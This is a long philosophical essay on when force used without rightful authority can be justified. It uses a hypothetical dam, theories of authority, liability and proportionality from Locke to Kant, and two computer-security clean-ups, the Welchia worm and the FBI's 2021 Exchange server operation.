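# Can coercion without rightful authority be justified, and on what conditions?

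## What does it mean to coerce without rightful authority?

Coercion without rightful authority is the use or threat of force by someone who has no right to be obeyed, whether from law, consent or office. A passer-by who pins down an attacker does this, and so does a conqueror. The question of when it is permissible comes up in the ethics of emergencies, in theories of how a first government could rightly begin, in debates about military intervention and, more recently, in proposals that a company or a state should forcibly stop others from building dangerous artificial intelligence. Most people would side with the passer-by and against the conqueror. Explaining the difference takes some care because "coercion", "authority" and "justified" each have several meanings.

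To distinguish the meanings, suppose several households live in a valley with no government or courts. Household B is building a dam that has a 10% chance of bursting, and if it bursts it will kill 20 people. (The expected toll is 0.1 × 20 = 2 deaths, though the actual toll will be either 0 or 20.) Household A is the strongest and could stop B by force, but nobody has appointed A to do so and B never agreed to take A's orders. Assume for now that the 10% figure is correct and that everyone knows it.

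### Coercion

Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Physical coercion determines how someone's body moves, as when one man pushes another to the floor or locks him up. Volitional coercion leaves the victim to act, but he must comply or suffer harm, as when a robber demands money at gunpoint. A could coerce B physically by carrying the builders off the site, or volitionally by threatening to burn B's barn unless the work stops.

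A could also pull the dam down at night while B sleeps. Nobody has moved B's body, and B has not given in to a threat, but it would be odd to deny that A used force against B. The philosopher J. R. Lucas's 1966 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, covers this case. For Lucas, a person suffers force when something happens to him or in his surroundings that he does not want and cannot prevent however hard he tries, or when something stops him, despite all his efforts, from doing what he could otherwise have done alone. He is coerced when he suffers such force or when the threat of it determines his behaviour. Lucas's definition is the more useful one for the valley because a powerful party will often find it easier to act against the dam than against its builder.

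Threats can look like offers. Suppose A has taken a tenth of B's harvest every year, and now proposes to stop if B gives up the dam. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat to go on robbing B compared with what A owes B. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article set the terms of the modern debate, discussed a slave owner who proposes not to give his slave the usual daily beating if the slave does as he asks. As Kiener reports, Nozick's test compares the proposal with the course of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the morally required one, in which nobody beats him, so the proposal is a threat. By the same test, A is threatening B. Critics have objected to giving the recipient's preference this role, but the example still shows why a strong party's description of its own generosity should not be taken at face value.

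Philosophers also disagree about whether coercion must be wrong to count as coercion. On what Kiener calls moralised views, a threat coerces only if it is illegitimate. An employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" coerces, but one who says "do your job or I will fire you" does not. On non-moralised views, a police officer who orders a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot coerces him as much as a robber would, and whether the officer does so rightly is a separate question. Asking whether A may coerce B requires the non-moralised sense, because on a moralised view a permissible threat by A would not be coercion, and the definition would settle the question.

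Coercion can be defined neutrally, but most writers treat it as a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it makes an act wrong unless other considerations outweigh it. Few think it always unjustified, because no society seems able to do without it. There is also an old presumption against coercion by private parties. Aquinas held that the power to coerce belongs to the whole people or to a public official, with a limited exception for the head of a household disciplining its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the relevant passages in its entry on coercion.

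### Three things called authority

If A wins every dispute in the valley, people may start to say that it has authority. Political philosophers say that a body has de facto authority when it keeps public order and people generally obey it because many of them believe it has a right to command, whether or not the belief is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes three moral statuses that people may have in mind when they say that a body has this right.

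The weakest conception of rightful authority is a liberty to rule. A body has this liberty when it is justified in issuing directives and enforcing them coercively, whether or not anyone has a duty to obey or to refrain from interfering with enforcement. The philosopher Robert Ladenson defended this conception. He called the right to rule a "justification right" and held that it implies nothing by itself about a subject's duty to comply.

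A normative power is the ability to change what people owe one another by following some procedure. A person who makes a promise, for example, gives herself a duty she did not have before. A legislature with such a power can set a speed limit of 55 miles an hour and thereby give drivers a duty to keep to it and a duty not to obstruct the police who enforce it. Some theorists say that the power creates only the duty not to interfere with enforcement.

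A full right to rule includes the liberty, the normative power, and a claim against the subjects to their obedience. Subjects owe this obedience to the ruler, much as a debtor owes money to a particular creditor, so a subject who disobeys does something she ought not to do and also wrongs the ruler.

Suppose A now tells B to stop building. If A has only the liberty, it may give the order and back it with force, but the order adds nothing to B's duties. If A has the normative power, B must stop because A says so. Most theorists hold that a legitimate authority's directives give reasons of this kind, which they call content-independent because the reasons come from the source of the directive and don't depend on the merits of what it requires.

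B may have a duty to stop that is separate from any duty to obey A, perhaps because nobody should expose 20 people to a 10% chance of death. B would have that duty even if A had kept silent or moved away. Hughes (2013), in *Law and the Entitlement to Coerce*, draws the same distinction between safety guidelines and laws. When following a guideline is morally required, the requirement comes from facts about safety and not from its publication by a public body, whereas most laws aim to change what people are obliged to do. Without authority, A's order is at best like the guideline. It may point to a duty that B already has, and A may even be permitted to enforce that duty, but B does not owe A obedience.

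Here, "rightful authority" means the full right to rule, based on consent, law or some other valid title. Ladenson takes authority to be justification for commanding and enforcing, so in his terms "justified coercion without authority" would be close to a contradiction. The stronger meaning leaves open whether coercion without rightful authority can be justified.

### Justification and legitimacy

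In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) argued that his contemporaries had confused two ways of judging a state. To justify the state, in his account, is to show that some achievable type of state is on balance morally permissible and that living under it is rationally preferable to every feasible alternative without a state. Anarchists deny that any state could meet this standard. Legitimacy, by contrast, concerns the relation between a particular state and a particular person. A state is legitimate with respect to her if it has the exclusive moral right to impose binding duties on her, to have her comply with them, and to use coercion if she does not.

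Simmons compares the state to a business. A firm can be efficient, honest and useful, and treat its willing customers well, without having a right to make an unwilling person its client or send her a bill. It could get that right only through something that had happened between it and her. Simmons, following Locke, thinks the same is true of states. Their virtues give people reasons to support them, or at least not to undermine them, but a right to direct and coerce a particular person has to come from the state's history with that person, and above all from her free consent. If A set up a dam inspectorate, staffed it with the best engineers in the valley and charged nothing, it would have authority over a neighbour who had signed up, but not over B, who had not.

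On this view, consent extracted by threat would not give A authority. Simmons holds that binding consent must be free and informed. Hobbes, by contrast, wrote that covenants extorted by fear are valid. If he was right, the strongest household could gain authority over the others by threatening them until they consented, which is a good reason to doubt his view.

Simmons accepts that, by his standard, no existing state is legitimate with respect to even a majority of its subjects. Many philosophers disagree, because if consent is necessary, someone can escape the authority of a perfectly just state by withholding it out of perversity, or to enjoy the state's benefits without sharing its burdens. Kant and those influenced by him hold that people have a duty to live together under public law, so the case for having a state is also most of the case that its members must obey it. Simmons replies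 that a person can usually respect others' rights and help the needy without becoming a member of any state. The dispute matters a great deal for actual states but little for A, at least at the start, because B has consented to nothing and the valley has no state whose merits could bind B without consent.

Simmons allows for A at the end of his article, where he adds that people can judge a state's particular acts, as well as whether it should exist and whether it has a right to rule. An act may be justified "simply because anyone would be justified in so acting". His example is the government of the Third Reich, which was neither justified nor legitimate but was still justified in prohibiting rape and punishing rapists. Simmons thinks that private people, too, may restrain a would-be rapist, and that anyone in an overloaded lifeboat may push away a swimmer who is about to swamp it, without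 any special warrant to decide such things.

Coercion can be permissible even though nobody owes obedience, because the permission attaches to the act. It comes from what is at stake in that act, so it gives the person who uses it no standing to issue further orders. If A may stop this dam, it does not follow that A may license the next one or tax the valley to pay for patrols. Everyone else, including household C, has the same permission as A.

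Simmons gives examples of such acts but no test for recognising them, and the dam is a harder case than his examples. The rapist intends the harm, whereas B presumably wants water, and there is a nine in ten chance that its dam will kill nobody. Simmons also denies that a state or a firm may force unwilling people to take part merely because it cannot survive without them. But B is doing more than keeping to itself. The objection to B is that it imposes a risk, which it would do whether or not it had joined anything. So the case falls between restraining an attacker, which almost everyone allows, and conscripting a bystander into a useful scheme, which Simmons rules out.

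Someone may be permitted to use force without having authority. Hughes argues that a government can also be entitled to make a law without being entitled to enforce it coercively. He imagines a society of morally very good people whose deliberative body publishes a code of property rules. Most people follow the code because they see the need for a single set of rules, and this wide acceptance gives even those who would have preferred different rules a strong moral reason to comply. The code therefore binds everyone, although nobody has threatened anyone. If Hughes is right, showing that someone has authority does not show that he may use force.

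### Infringing a right and violating it

Most of the writers above assume that B has rights in the valley even without a government to protect them, including a claim that others keep off its land and leave its timber alone. If A breaks the dam, it acts against that claim, but breaking the dam may still be permissible. Philosophers who write about rights therefore distinguish infringing a right from violating it. To infringe a right is to act against the right-holder's claim, and to violate it is to do so without sufficient justification.

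The permissible kind is common in ordinary life. Simmons gives the example of someone who breaks a promise to meet for lunch in order to help a sick friend. He uses it to show that an act can be justified on balance even though it contains an element that would otherwise be impermissible. The example also applies here. The person left waiting had a claim, and still had it after the friend fell ill. That is why the person who broke the promise should apologize, and perhaps offer to pay for the next lunch.

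The same goes for the dam. If A has a good enough reason to break it, A infringes B's rights without violating them, and may still owe B something afterwards, such as the price of the timber or help finding water another way. If A's reason is not good enough, breaking the dam is itself a wrong, and paying for the timber does not make it right. B may also have lost its claim through its own conduct, which philosophers call liability. In that case A infringes no right by breaking the dam and may owe no compensation. But a neighbour whose field floods when A drains the reservoir has done nothing to lose her rights, so A needs a justification that it could give to her.

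Some philosophers dislike the idea that a right can be permissibly infringed. They would say that B never had a right to keep up a dangerous dam. They then need another explanation for why A might owe B compensation, which is easier to explain if we distinguish infringing a right from violating it.

### Three conditions

A good reason to stop B does not settle how A may do so, or how A may use its position once the dam is gone. Three conditions might be placed on an intervener, the powerful party that coerces without rightful authority. Different writers give the reasons for these conditions, and someone can accept one while rejecting the others.

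The order-building condition requires the intervener's force to aim at, and be suited to producing, a lawful order that also binds the intervener. One reason comes from Kant, who observed that without public law, no judge is competent to give a rightful verdict when people dispute their rights. If A merely wins, B has lost to a stronger neighbour, and strength will settle their next quarrel too. A valley council that could overrule A would change that. The condition is implausible as a rule for every use of force, since we don't expect a passer-by who stops a rape to set up a court. It has more appeal when one household's coercion amounts to deciding what everyone else in the valley may build.

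The least-coercive-means condition requires the intervener to use the mildest measure that works well enough. If coercion is a wrong that needs outweighing, then any coercion beyond what is needed is unjustified, because it brings no benefit to outweigh the wrong. Hughes gives a further reason in his discussion of governments. He argues that whether they may enforce a law coercively depends partly on how far people would comply without coercion, and that any enforcement mechanism risks injuring the innocent. A household with no right to make laws can hardly be held to a looser standard. A should therefore find out whether B would accept help with a stronger spillway before threatening B's barn. What the condition requires depends heavily on what counts as "well enough", since persuasion that lowers the risk from 10% to 8% achieves something but does little for the 20 people who might die.

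The relinquishment condition requires the intervener to commit publicly and credibly to giving up its power. It addresses a worry found in Locke, who thought that rulers could be worse oppressors than the ordinary inhabitants of a lawless country because rulers can organise force. A household strong enough to stop any dam could also take any harvest, and the valley has no court to hear complaints. If A publicly promises to give up its power, and something would make it keep that promise, the other households have some protection. But the promise may conflict with the demand that A build a lawful order, since a new council will need someone to enforce its decisions and only A can. A could meet both conditions by handing its power over to the council, but not by simply withdrawing.

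## What may a person with no authority do by force in an emergency?

People who argue for larger kinds of unauthorised coercion usually start from cases like the passer-by who pins down an attacker, and ask how far the permission to use force extends.

John Locke thought a person with no authority may do a great deal by force. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he describes people in the state of nature as free to act as they see fit within the law of nature, a moral law that forbids them to harm one another's life, liberty, health or goods. They are also equal, so nobody has more power or jurisdiction than anyone else. Locke concludes that each person may enforce this law, and may punish those who break it as much as is needed to hinder further breaches. He argues that the law would be useless if nobody had the power to enforce it, and that among equals nobody could have that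 power unless everybody did.

In an example from Essential Scholars (2022), a series of introductions to political thinkers, Abe tries to enslave Bea on an island where only the two of them live. Bea may use force or deception to stop him. If he succeeds, she may escape, take reparations from him and punish him. Locke calls these rights together the executive power of the law of nature.

Household A has this power, but so does every other household in the valley, and A's strength does not give it a larger share. Most of the rights included in the power would not help A, because B has not yet harmed anyone. There is no damage to repair and, unless endangering people is already an offence, nothing to punish. A is left with the right to defend the 20 people below the dam. Locke did not want anyone to rely on private enforcement for long. He granted that the state of nature was unsafe and thought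 civil government was the proper remedy.

One can accept that a private person may defend others but doubt that she may punish anybody. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave a simple reason for allowing the defence of others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021). If an attacker has lost his right not to be harmed, that is a fact about him, so anyone able to act on it may do so, not only the victim.

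### From a borrowed car to a state

Christopher Heath Wellman, an American philosopher, asks whether we may coerce someone who, unlike an attacker, has done nothing wrong. Amy has a seizure and will die unless Beth gets her to a hospital at once. The only car nearby belongs to Cathy, who is not there to ask. Wellman thinks Beth may take the car, and most people would agree. His principle, which he calls samaritanism, is that one may do what is necessary to rescue someone from serious peril if doing so imposes no unreasonable burden on others. So Beth may not take the car if a taxi is waiting, and she may not cut off Cathy's arm even if that is the only way to save Amy.

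Wellman then treats a state that coerces people without their consent as Beth's case on a much larger scale. He makes three factual claims: states supply vital benefits, above all peace and the protection of basic rights; nobody could have these benefits without a state; and states can supply them without placing unreasonable burdens on those they coerce. He thinks private protection firms could not replace the state because some people would never sign up and each firm would side with its own clients, so quarrels between neighbours would grow into quarrels between firms.

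In this argument, the benefit to others justifies the state in coercing a person. Wellman, in *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?* (2005), a debate with Simmons, concedes that a rugged individualist might prefer to take her chances without a state, so a state cannot justify coercing everyone by what each of them gains. In a passage that *Political & Legal Obligation* (2009) quotes, he insists that a state may coerce even someone who gains nothing, because only uniform coercion across a territory can rescue anyone in it from the state of nature.

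The analogy between Beth and the state is weaker than it looks, because Amy will die if Beth doesn't get the car, whereas a state will survive one person's tax evasion. Wellman admits this, and explains why each person must still obey by adding a principle of fairness, that it is unfair to leave obeying to others. Rescue alone therefore supports a permission to coerce but not a duty to obey. (Wellman calls a state with this permission legitimate, but he means less by the word than Simmons does.) The same difference also casts doubt on the permission, since if the state would survive without coercing Smith, coercing Smith is not necessary to rescue anyone. Wellman has to say that uniform coercion is necessary, even if coercing any one person is not.

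A rescuer should also go where the need is greatest. If Cathy's car had room for one patient and Diana were closer to death than Amy, Beth ought to take Diana. Similarly, a state justified only by rescue would have to spend its money on the worst-off people anywhere, but most people expect a state to look after its own citizens first. Wellman replies that compatriots, unlike foreigners, contribute to the political benefits we enjoy. That may be a good reason to favour them, but it depends on reciprocity, and Beth had no duty of reciprocity to Amy.

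The samaritan argument does not require the rescuer to be a state already. Household A could use it to claim that only its own uniform coercion can save the valley from feuds. It would have to show that every milder arrangement would fail, which is much harder than showing that Amy needs a hospital.

Michael Huemer, another American philosopher, uses the same kind of case to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), he imagines a lifeboat that will sink unless most of the passengers bail out water. They won't listen, so one passenger draws a gun and orders them to bail. The passenger seems justified. But he may compel only what averts the disaster, so he may not go on to order them at gunpoint to stop eating crisps for their health or to give money to his friend.

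Huemer argues that we should judge a state's coercion as we would judge the same coercion by a private person acting for the same reasons. He thinks that neither a social contract nor elections nor the benefits of government exempt officials from this standard. In his view, most of what states do fails that test, and private agencies could provide protection without a state.

Wellman and Huemer can agree about the car and the lifeboat. They disagree about whether people could live in reasonable safety without a state, and so about how much coercion is necessary. If Huemer is right, A's lack of authority does not make A's coercion harder to justify than a government's, because the same test applies to the act itself, whoever does it.

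### Who has lost the right not to be harmed

The test is easier to pass when the force falls on someone who is liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts harm to such a person with harm justified as the lesser evil. A man who tries to murder his rival out of jealousy cannot complain if the rival kills him, and the attacker may not fight back. In a lesser-evil case, an engineer diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side-track, where it will kill a workman. Many people think the engineer may do this, but the workman has lost no right, so killing him to save only slightly more lives would not be justified.

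Philosophers disagree about what makes someone liable to defensive force. On the culpability account, a person who threatens others is liable only if she is to blame for the threat. Thomson thought blame was irrelevant. In her example, the wind blows an innocent person down a well, and the person will crush you when she lands. Thomson held that you may kill her, because she is about to violate your right not to be killed. Critics reply that, by this reasoning, a falling stone could violate your rights too.

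Jeff McMahan and Michael Otsuka take the middle position that liability requires moral responsibility. Otsuka's test is whether the person is of sound mind, controls her actions and knows that they are dangerous. McMahan applies the account to a careful driver who loses control of her car and skids towards a pedestrian. She is not to blame, but she chose to drive knowing that it carries a small risk, so he thinks it is fairer that she, rather than the pedestrian, should bear the harm. Jonathan Quong disagrees, because he thinks careful driving benefits everyone enough that nobody has a right that others refrain from it. In his view, a person becomes liable by treating someone else as though they lacked a right that they have.

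B has a weaker defence against liability than the driver on all of these views, because it knows the odds and few would call building such a dam a prudent practice from which everyone gains. But the driver's car is already skidding, while B's dam is still standing and has a nine in ten chance of holding. If liability depends on what is actually going to happen, B is liable only if the dam would have burst, and nobody can tell in advance whether it would. To hold B liable now, A has to argue that imposing such a risk already wrongs the people below.

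A's use of force may also harm people other than B. Suppose Annabel makes arrows, Annika dips them in poison and Andy shoots them at a victim, who can save herself only by shooting one of the two women. It would be odd to say that she must spare them because they are only suppliers. A quarry owner who sells B stone knowing what it is for resembles Annabel. If she thinks B is building a barn, she is much closer to a bystander, as are B's children, who sleep beside the site. A therefore needs a different kind of justification for harming the children or an unknowing supplier than for harming B.

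### Necessity and proportionality

Even a liable person keeps some protection. In 1879, a British royal commission stated that the common law allows people to use force to prevent crimes, but only if less violent means would not be enough and the harm done is not disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. The European Court of Human Rights quoted this passage in *McCann and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1995).

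Proportionality compares an act with doing no harm. If Angela is about to slap Victoria, and Victoria can stop her only by killing her with a flamethrower, Victoria must take the slap. McMahan distinguishes narrow proportionality, which limits what one may do to people who are liable, from wide proportionality, which limits what one may do to people who are not. Under narrow proportionality, a victim may do more harm to an attacker than the attacker threatens, and may kill several attackers to save one life. McMahan (2016), in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, says that a bystander's death is proportionate only if it is substantially less bad than the harm the act would prevent, which normally rules out killing one bystander to save one victim. Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, argues that liability and lesser-evil justifications weigh the same factors but require a different balance between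 them.

Whether a defensive act is necessary depends on what else the defender could do. On a simple definition, he must use the least harmful means that would avert the threat. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, refines this by requiring the defender to count harm to bystanders as well as to the attacker, and to give the bystanders' harm more weight. The defender must also judge by the evidence a reasonable person in his position would have. If he has no way of knowing that a button under his desk would raise a barrier, he does not act wrongly by failing to press it.

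Necessity is also hard to apply when the less harmful measure is less likely to work. Suppose a defender has a 0.9 chance of surviving if he shoots his attacker, but only a 0.5 chance if he disarms her and breaks her rib. If necessity always required the less harmful option, he would have to disarm her even if the chance of success were 0.1. If necessity allowed the most effective proportionate option, he could kill her merely to raise his chance of surviving from 0.85 to 0.9. Lazar rejects both results and doubts that any fixed threshold would do better.

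Lazar's solution is to compare the options in pairs. A harmful option is necessary only if, compared with each less harmful alternative, the extra risk it averts justifies the extra risk it imposes. Lazar writes each option as [harm inflicted, harm averted], after weighting the harms by who suffers them. If the choice is between [10, 10] and [15, 14], the defender must choose [10, 10], because the other option inflicts five more units of harm to avert four more.

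The least-coercive-means condition is most plausible if it requires an intervener to justify each increase in force by what that increase achieves, but does not require them to choose a mild measure that barely works.

A defender may not have to choose the least harmful option. Suppose a victim can save his life either by pushing his attacker off a ledge, which will break the attacker's leg, or by jumping off and breaking his own arm. Most people think he may push, although a broken leg is the greater harm. Likewise, the 20 people below the dam need not leave their homes permanently to spare B, though it seems reasonable to ask them to sleep on higher ground during a storm. Some philosophers also think that the defender must consider other good he could do. If A has only enough people for one job, and could save as many lives by mending a bridge, it is doubtful that A needs to attack anybody.

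A's past conduct may matter too. A man who destroys his own Taser as an attacker approaches has a poor claim that he had to use his gun. In *McCann*, British soldiers had shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar, believing that they were about to set off a bomb. The court accepted that the soldiers' belief was honest, but found by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them. If A refused last year to lend B an engineer, it cannot simply claim this year that force is the only option left. Jonas Haeg, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, thinks that such a history counts against defenders only when the person they face is not culpable, and that even then it makes the defence harder to justify without ruling it out.

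### The dam in figures

Suppose A can block the road B uses to get its stone, storm the dam, or do nothing. Without more stone, B would have to build a lower dam, which would reduce the risk to 2%. Storming the dam would remove the risk, but the fighting would cause one expected death.

| What A does | Risk of a burst | Expected deaths below the dam | Expected deaths in the fighting | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
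| Nothing | 10% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Blocks the stone | 2% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Storms the dam | 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If A could not block the stone, storming would look defensible, at least if the people it killed were all builders who knew the danger, because it would be expected to save two lives for one lost. If they were bystanders, that margin would probably be too small to justify storming.

The blockade changes the answer because storming the dam is expected to take one more life than the blockade would and to save only 0.4 more. A could justify storming only by counting a death at the dam as no more than 0.4 of a death below it. That discount might be acceptable if the people at the dam were murderers, but it is hard to accept when they are trying to store water.

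Now suppose that the blockade leaks. B hauls stone over the hills at night, and the risk falls only to 8%. That leaves 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 expected deaths, so storming would save 1.6 more lives than the blockade at the cost of one. More generally, let r be the risk that the blockade leaves, and let w be the weight of a death at the dam relative to a death below it. Storming is necessary only if

w ≤ 20r.

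With r = 2% the limit on w is 0.4, and with r = 8% it is 1.6. For any weight between those two, A must settle for the blockade in the first case and may storm in the second, so the verdict doesn't depend on a precise view of how much the builders' lives should count. If the blockade achieves nothing, r stays at 10% and the limit is 2, the same limit that the proportionality test gives when storming is compared with doing nothing. Lazar shows that, in general, any harm that is necessary is also proportionate as long as doing no harm is an option.

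The formula also gives the risk that the people below must bear to spare B. Each of them dies if the dam bursts, so each must bear a risk of up to w/20. If a builder's death counts the same as theirs (w = 1), that is 5%, which seems a lot to ask of people who have done nothing, for the sake of those who endangered them. If it counts half as much, they must bear 2.5%. If it counts for nothing, they need not bear any extra risk, and A could kill a builder to remove even the smallest risk to them. Lazar finds such an absolute discount implausible, and it is especially implausible here because B means no harm. So w is above 0 and probably below 1 for builders who know the risk, but none of these theories gives an exact number.

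The people who die may not all be builders. Suppose the one expected death is made up of 0.6 deaths among the builders, 0.3 among A's own people and a 0.1 chance that a child asleep near the site is killed. For illustration, count a builder's death as 0.5, a death on A's side as 1 and the child's as 5. The weighted cost is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1, nearly half of it from the risk to the child. A may then storm only if the blockade would leave a risk of at least 5.5%. Many philosophers would require a higher risk, because A would cause the deaths in the fighting but would only fail to prevent those from a flood.

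Several philosophers think that one may not defend people who validly refuse the help. On one version of this view, the defender must not count any benefit to those who refuse. If 12 of the 20 people below would rather take their chances than have A kill for them, only the other eight count. Compared with doing nothing, storming would then save 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 expected lives, and at equal weights A could no longer justify taking one. The obvious objection is that the eight who do want protection lose it because their neighbours declined.

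Suppose A storms the dam when the blockade would have been enough. Some philosophers hold that people are liable only to necessary harm, in which case A wrongs the builders, who may have a right to fight back. Others hold that the builders are liable because of what they did, so A acts wrongly without wronging them. Philosophers also disagree about whether the neighbour whose field floods may resist even when A is fully justified.

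### Two clean-ups of other people's computers

Two incidents in computer security show how the rules apply in real cases. In August 2003, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) called Blaster infected hundreds of thousands of Windows machines. A week later, an unknown author released a second worm, known as Welchia or Nachi. It entered computers without their owners' consent, removed Blaster and tried to install the Microsoft update that would keep Blaster out. The author had also programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

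Welchia was apparently meant as a rescue, but its search for more machines produced so much traffic that it clogged the networks it passed through. It disrupted check-in at Air Canada and slowed the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. In September, the State Department's system for checking visa applicants was down for several hours.

The owners of infected machines endangered others because their computers were spreading Blaster, but few of them knew it. McMahan discusses a man whose phone a terrorist has secretly wired to a bomb, so that making a call will set it off. McMahan thinks the man is not liable because he has no reason to suspect anything. Many of the owners were in a similar position, though some had ignored warnings. Welchia also entered machines that Blaster had not reached, and it slowed networks whose owners had installed every update. Those owners were bystanders,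 so harming them could be justified only if the benefits were far greater than the harm, and it is doubtful that they were.

Necessity is less clear. Microsoft had published the update about a month before Blaster appeared, and anyone could install it. Waiting for people to do so was a milder measure that worked slowly, like the leaky blockade. The author could reasonably have thought that something more was needed, but it counts against him that, even on the evidence he had at the time, he had no good reason to think he could control a program that copied itself across the world.

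The second incident began in early 2021, when hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers in many countries and left hidden entry points so that they could return. Many owners found and removed the entry points, but hundreds of servers in the United States still had them. In April, a federal court in Texas authorised the FBI to remove entry points without first asking the owners. On 13 April, the Justice Department announced that agents had copied and deleted the entry points left by one hacking group, but had not installed updates or removed other malicious software. The FBI was trying to notify the owners.

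By Lazar's standard, this was a much better intervention. The FBI chose its targets individually, changed very little on each server and acted after public warnings had failed to reach these owners. One objection is that the owners, who were victims of a crime, had not consented, and some would learn only later that the government had accessed their servers. Critics also worried that one careful operation would make broader ones easier to approve.

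The FBI had a court's authority and Welchia's author did not, but the two cases also differ in care, scale and side effects, so comparing them cannot show how much the authority mattered to whether each clean-up was justified. Huemer could say that the warrant was valuable only because a judge's review made a careless operation less likely, and that an equally careful private clean-up would have been just as permissible. A defender of authority would answer that the owners live under the law that the judge applied and can complain to officials, whereas nobody knows who wrote Welchia. A careful clean-up by a private stranger would be a better test. It would still be illegal in most countries, but many people would probably find it much harder to condemn than Welchia.

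### When one act is not enough

Beth has to bring the car back, and the passenger with the gun has to put it away when the boat is dry.

The dam is harder to fit into this pattern, because the least harmful measure may be the one that most resembles government. Storming the dam takes a morning, while the blockade, which is milder, lasts for as long as B wants to build. A has to guard the quarry road, search carts and decide whether a load of stone is for the dam or for a barn. It must stop the quarry owner and household C as well as B, and deal with smugglers. After a year of this, A is making rules, applying them and settling disputes about them, although it set out only to prevent one flood.

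Even if A describes each search as a new act of defence and repeats the calculation every morning, the calculation only picks among given options. It cannot determine how much risk any household may impose on the others, who should pay for the guards, or who should hear B's complaint that the last load really was for a barn. Each household could answer these questions for itself, but if they are equals, as Locke holds, A's answers have no more weight than B's. Locke's remedy was civil government, but the valley has none, and A is the only household strong enough to force the others to join one.

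## May one force others into a legal order where none exists?

On Immanuel Kant's view, A may force the other households into a common government, and they have no right to refuse. Kant argued in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), his main work on law and politics, that without public law, nobody's claim to a field or a stream binds other people as a right should. He concluded that people who live side by side owe it to one another to set up a government. This argument does not depend on how dangerous the dam is. It also differs from Locke's, because Locke wanted a government to protect rights that people already have.

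### Force that protects freedom

Kant holds that people have only one right from birth, which is freedom. *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes his definition of freedom as "independence from being constrained by another's choice". Kant adds that each person's freedom must be compatible with everyone else's under a universal law.

Freedom in this sense is different from getting what one wants. In *Authority and Coercion*, the philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives the example of a slave with a kind master. The slave may have many options, but he is unfree because they all depend on the master's permission. A man who grows mushrooms in the shade of his neighbour's garage loses no freedom when the neighbour pulls the garage down, because he never had a right to the shade. The first example already counts against A, because if the other households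 can act only with A's permission, A is their master, however well it treats them.

Kant describes rightful coercion as hindering a hindrance to freedom. I may hold on to my coat if you try to take it, and I may take it back if you already have, even if you took it by an honest mistake. I don't need your consent in either case, and you lose nothing that was yours. For Kant, force that only protects or restores what belongs to someone needs no outweighing, whereas most of the writers discussed so far treat coercion as a wrong or a harm that something else has to outweigh. But he then has to explain how anything outside a person's body comes to belong to her.

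### What is missing in the valley

Ripstein finds three separate defects in Kant's state of nature (*Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of his 2009 book on Kant).

Suppose B fences an empty meadow where C could previously graze sheep. C is now supposed to stay out, even when B is away. B has given C a new duty by an act in which C had no part. Kant objects that a unilateral will, the will of one party, is not a law for anyone else. The fence can bind C only if an omnilateral will, which represents everyone through public institutions, authorises people to acquire land in this way. B would still act alone, but he would be using a power that everyone, including C, had given him.

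Simmons thinks imposing duties on others in this way is ordinary. People do it when they occupy a public tennis court for an afternoon, patent an invention or buy a rare stamp that others were saving up for. Ripstein replies that public tennis courts and patent offices already presuppose a public authority. The buyer of the stamp gives nobody a new duty, since her rivals already had a duty not to take it from the previous owner. This answers the examples, but a Lockean could still say that C always had a duty to respect whatever others fairly acquire, and that the fence only makes this duty apply to one more thing.

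Even if everyone agreed about who owned what, they would still lack assurance. Kant says that I have no obligation to leave other people's things alone unless they assure me that they will leave mine alone. Hobbes made a similar point about prudence, since nobody wants to keep a bargain first and be cheated, but Ripstein reads Kant's point as one about equality. If C leaves B's hay alone while B remains free to take C's, then C's hay is available for B's purposes. C may accept this out of generosity, but B has no right to demand that. The problem would therefore remain among people of good will, even if they never fought.

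The households may also disagree about how a rule applies. B and C may both accept that a stream divides their land, but disagree about where the boundary lies after a flood moves the stream. Ripstein asks whether someone accepts an offer when she posts her letter or when the other party receives it. Right requires an answer but does not supply one, and neither party has to defer to the other's reading.

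Kant's remedy for the first defect is a legislature, for the second an executive and for the third a court. Ripstein argues that none of them works without the others. Without a legislature, the officials of the executive and the court would impose their own choices. Without an executive, people who obeyed the legislature and the court would be at the mercy of people who did not. The valley might get by on custom for generations, and Kant does not deny that such societies exist. But their members can withdraw whenever the customs no longer suit them.

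Kant calls rights to external things provisional until these institutions exist. On Ripstein's reading, a provisional right permits little more than holding on to what one physically has, because others can take it only by laying hands on its holder. Other interpreters think it also obliges others to keep off for as long as they refuse to put the dispute before a common judge. Kant's text gives them some support, since he writes that someone who is prepared to enter a civil condition may rightfully resist those who are not, and that this advantage lasts only while the others hold out. On that reading, whoever is willing to accept a judge has the advantage in a quarrel over land, regardless of who is stronger.

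A person's right to her own body is not provisional, since she has it without doing anything to acquire it. The people below the dam may therefore defend themselves, and presumably A may help them. But even this right is hard to apply without a judge. Ripstein asks whether I wrong you if, without touching you, I startle you with a shout while you stand at the edge of a cliff. It is at least as hard to say whether a dam with a 10% chance of bursting already wrongs the people below it. A may believe in good faith that it is defending them, and B that it is defending itself against A, but nobody in the valley has the authority to decide which of them is the aggressor.

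### Why nobody may stay out

Kant concludes that if people are to own things rightfully, each must be permitted to force those with whom he comes into conflict over possessions to enter a civil constitution with him. Under his postulate of public right, people who cannot avoid living side by side have a corresponding duty to leave the state of nature and enter a rightful condition together.

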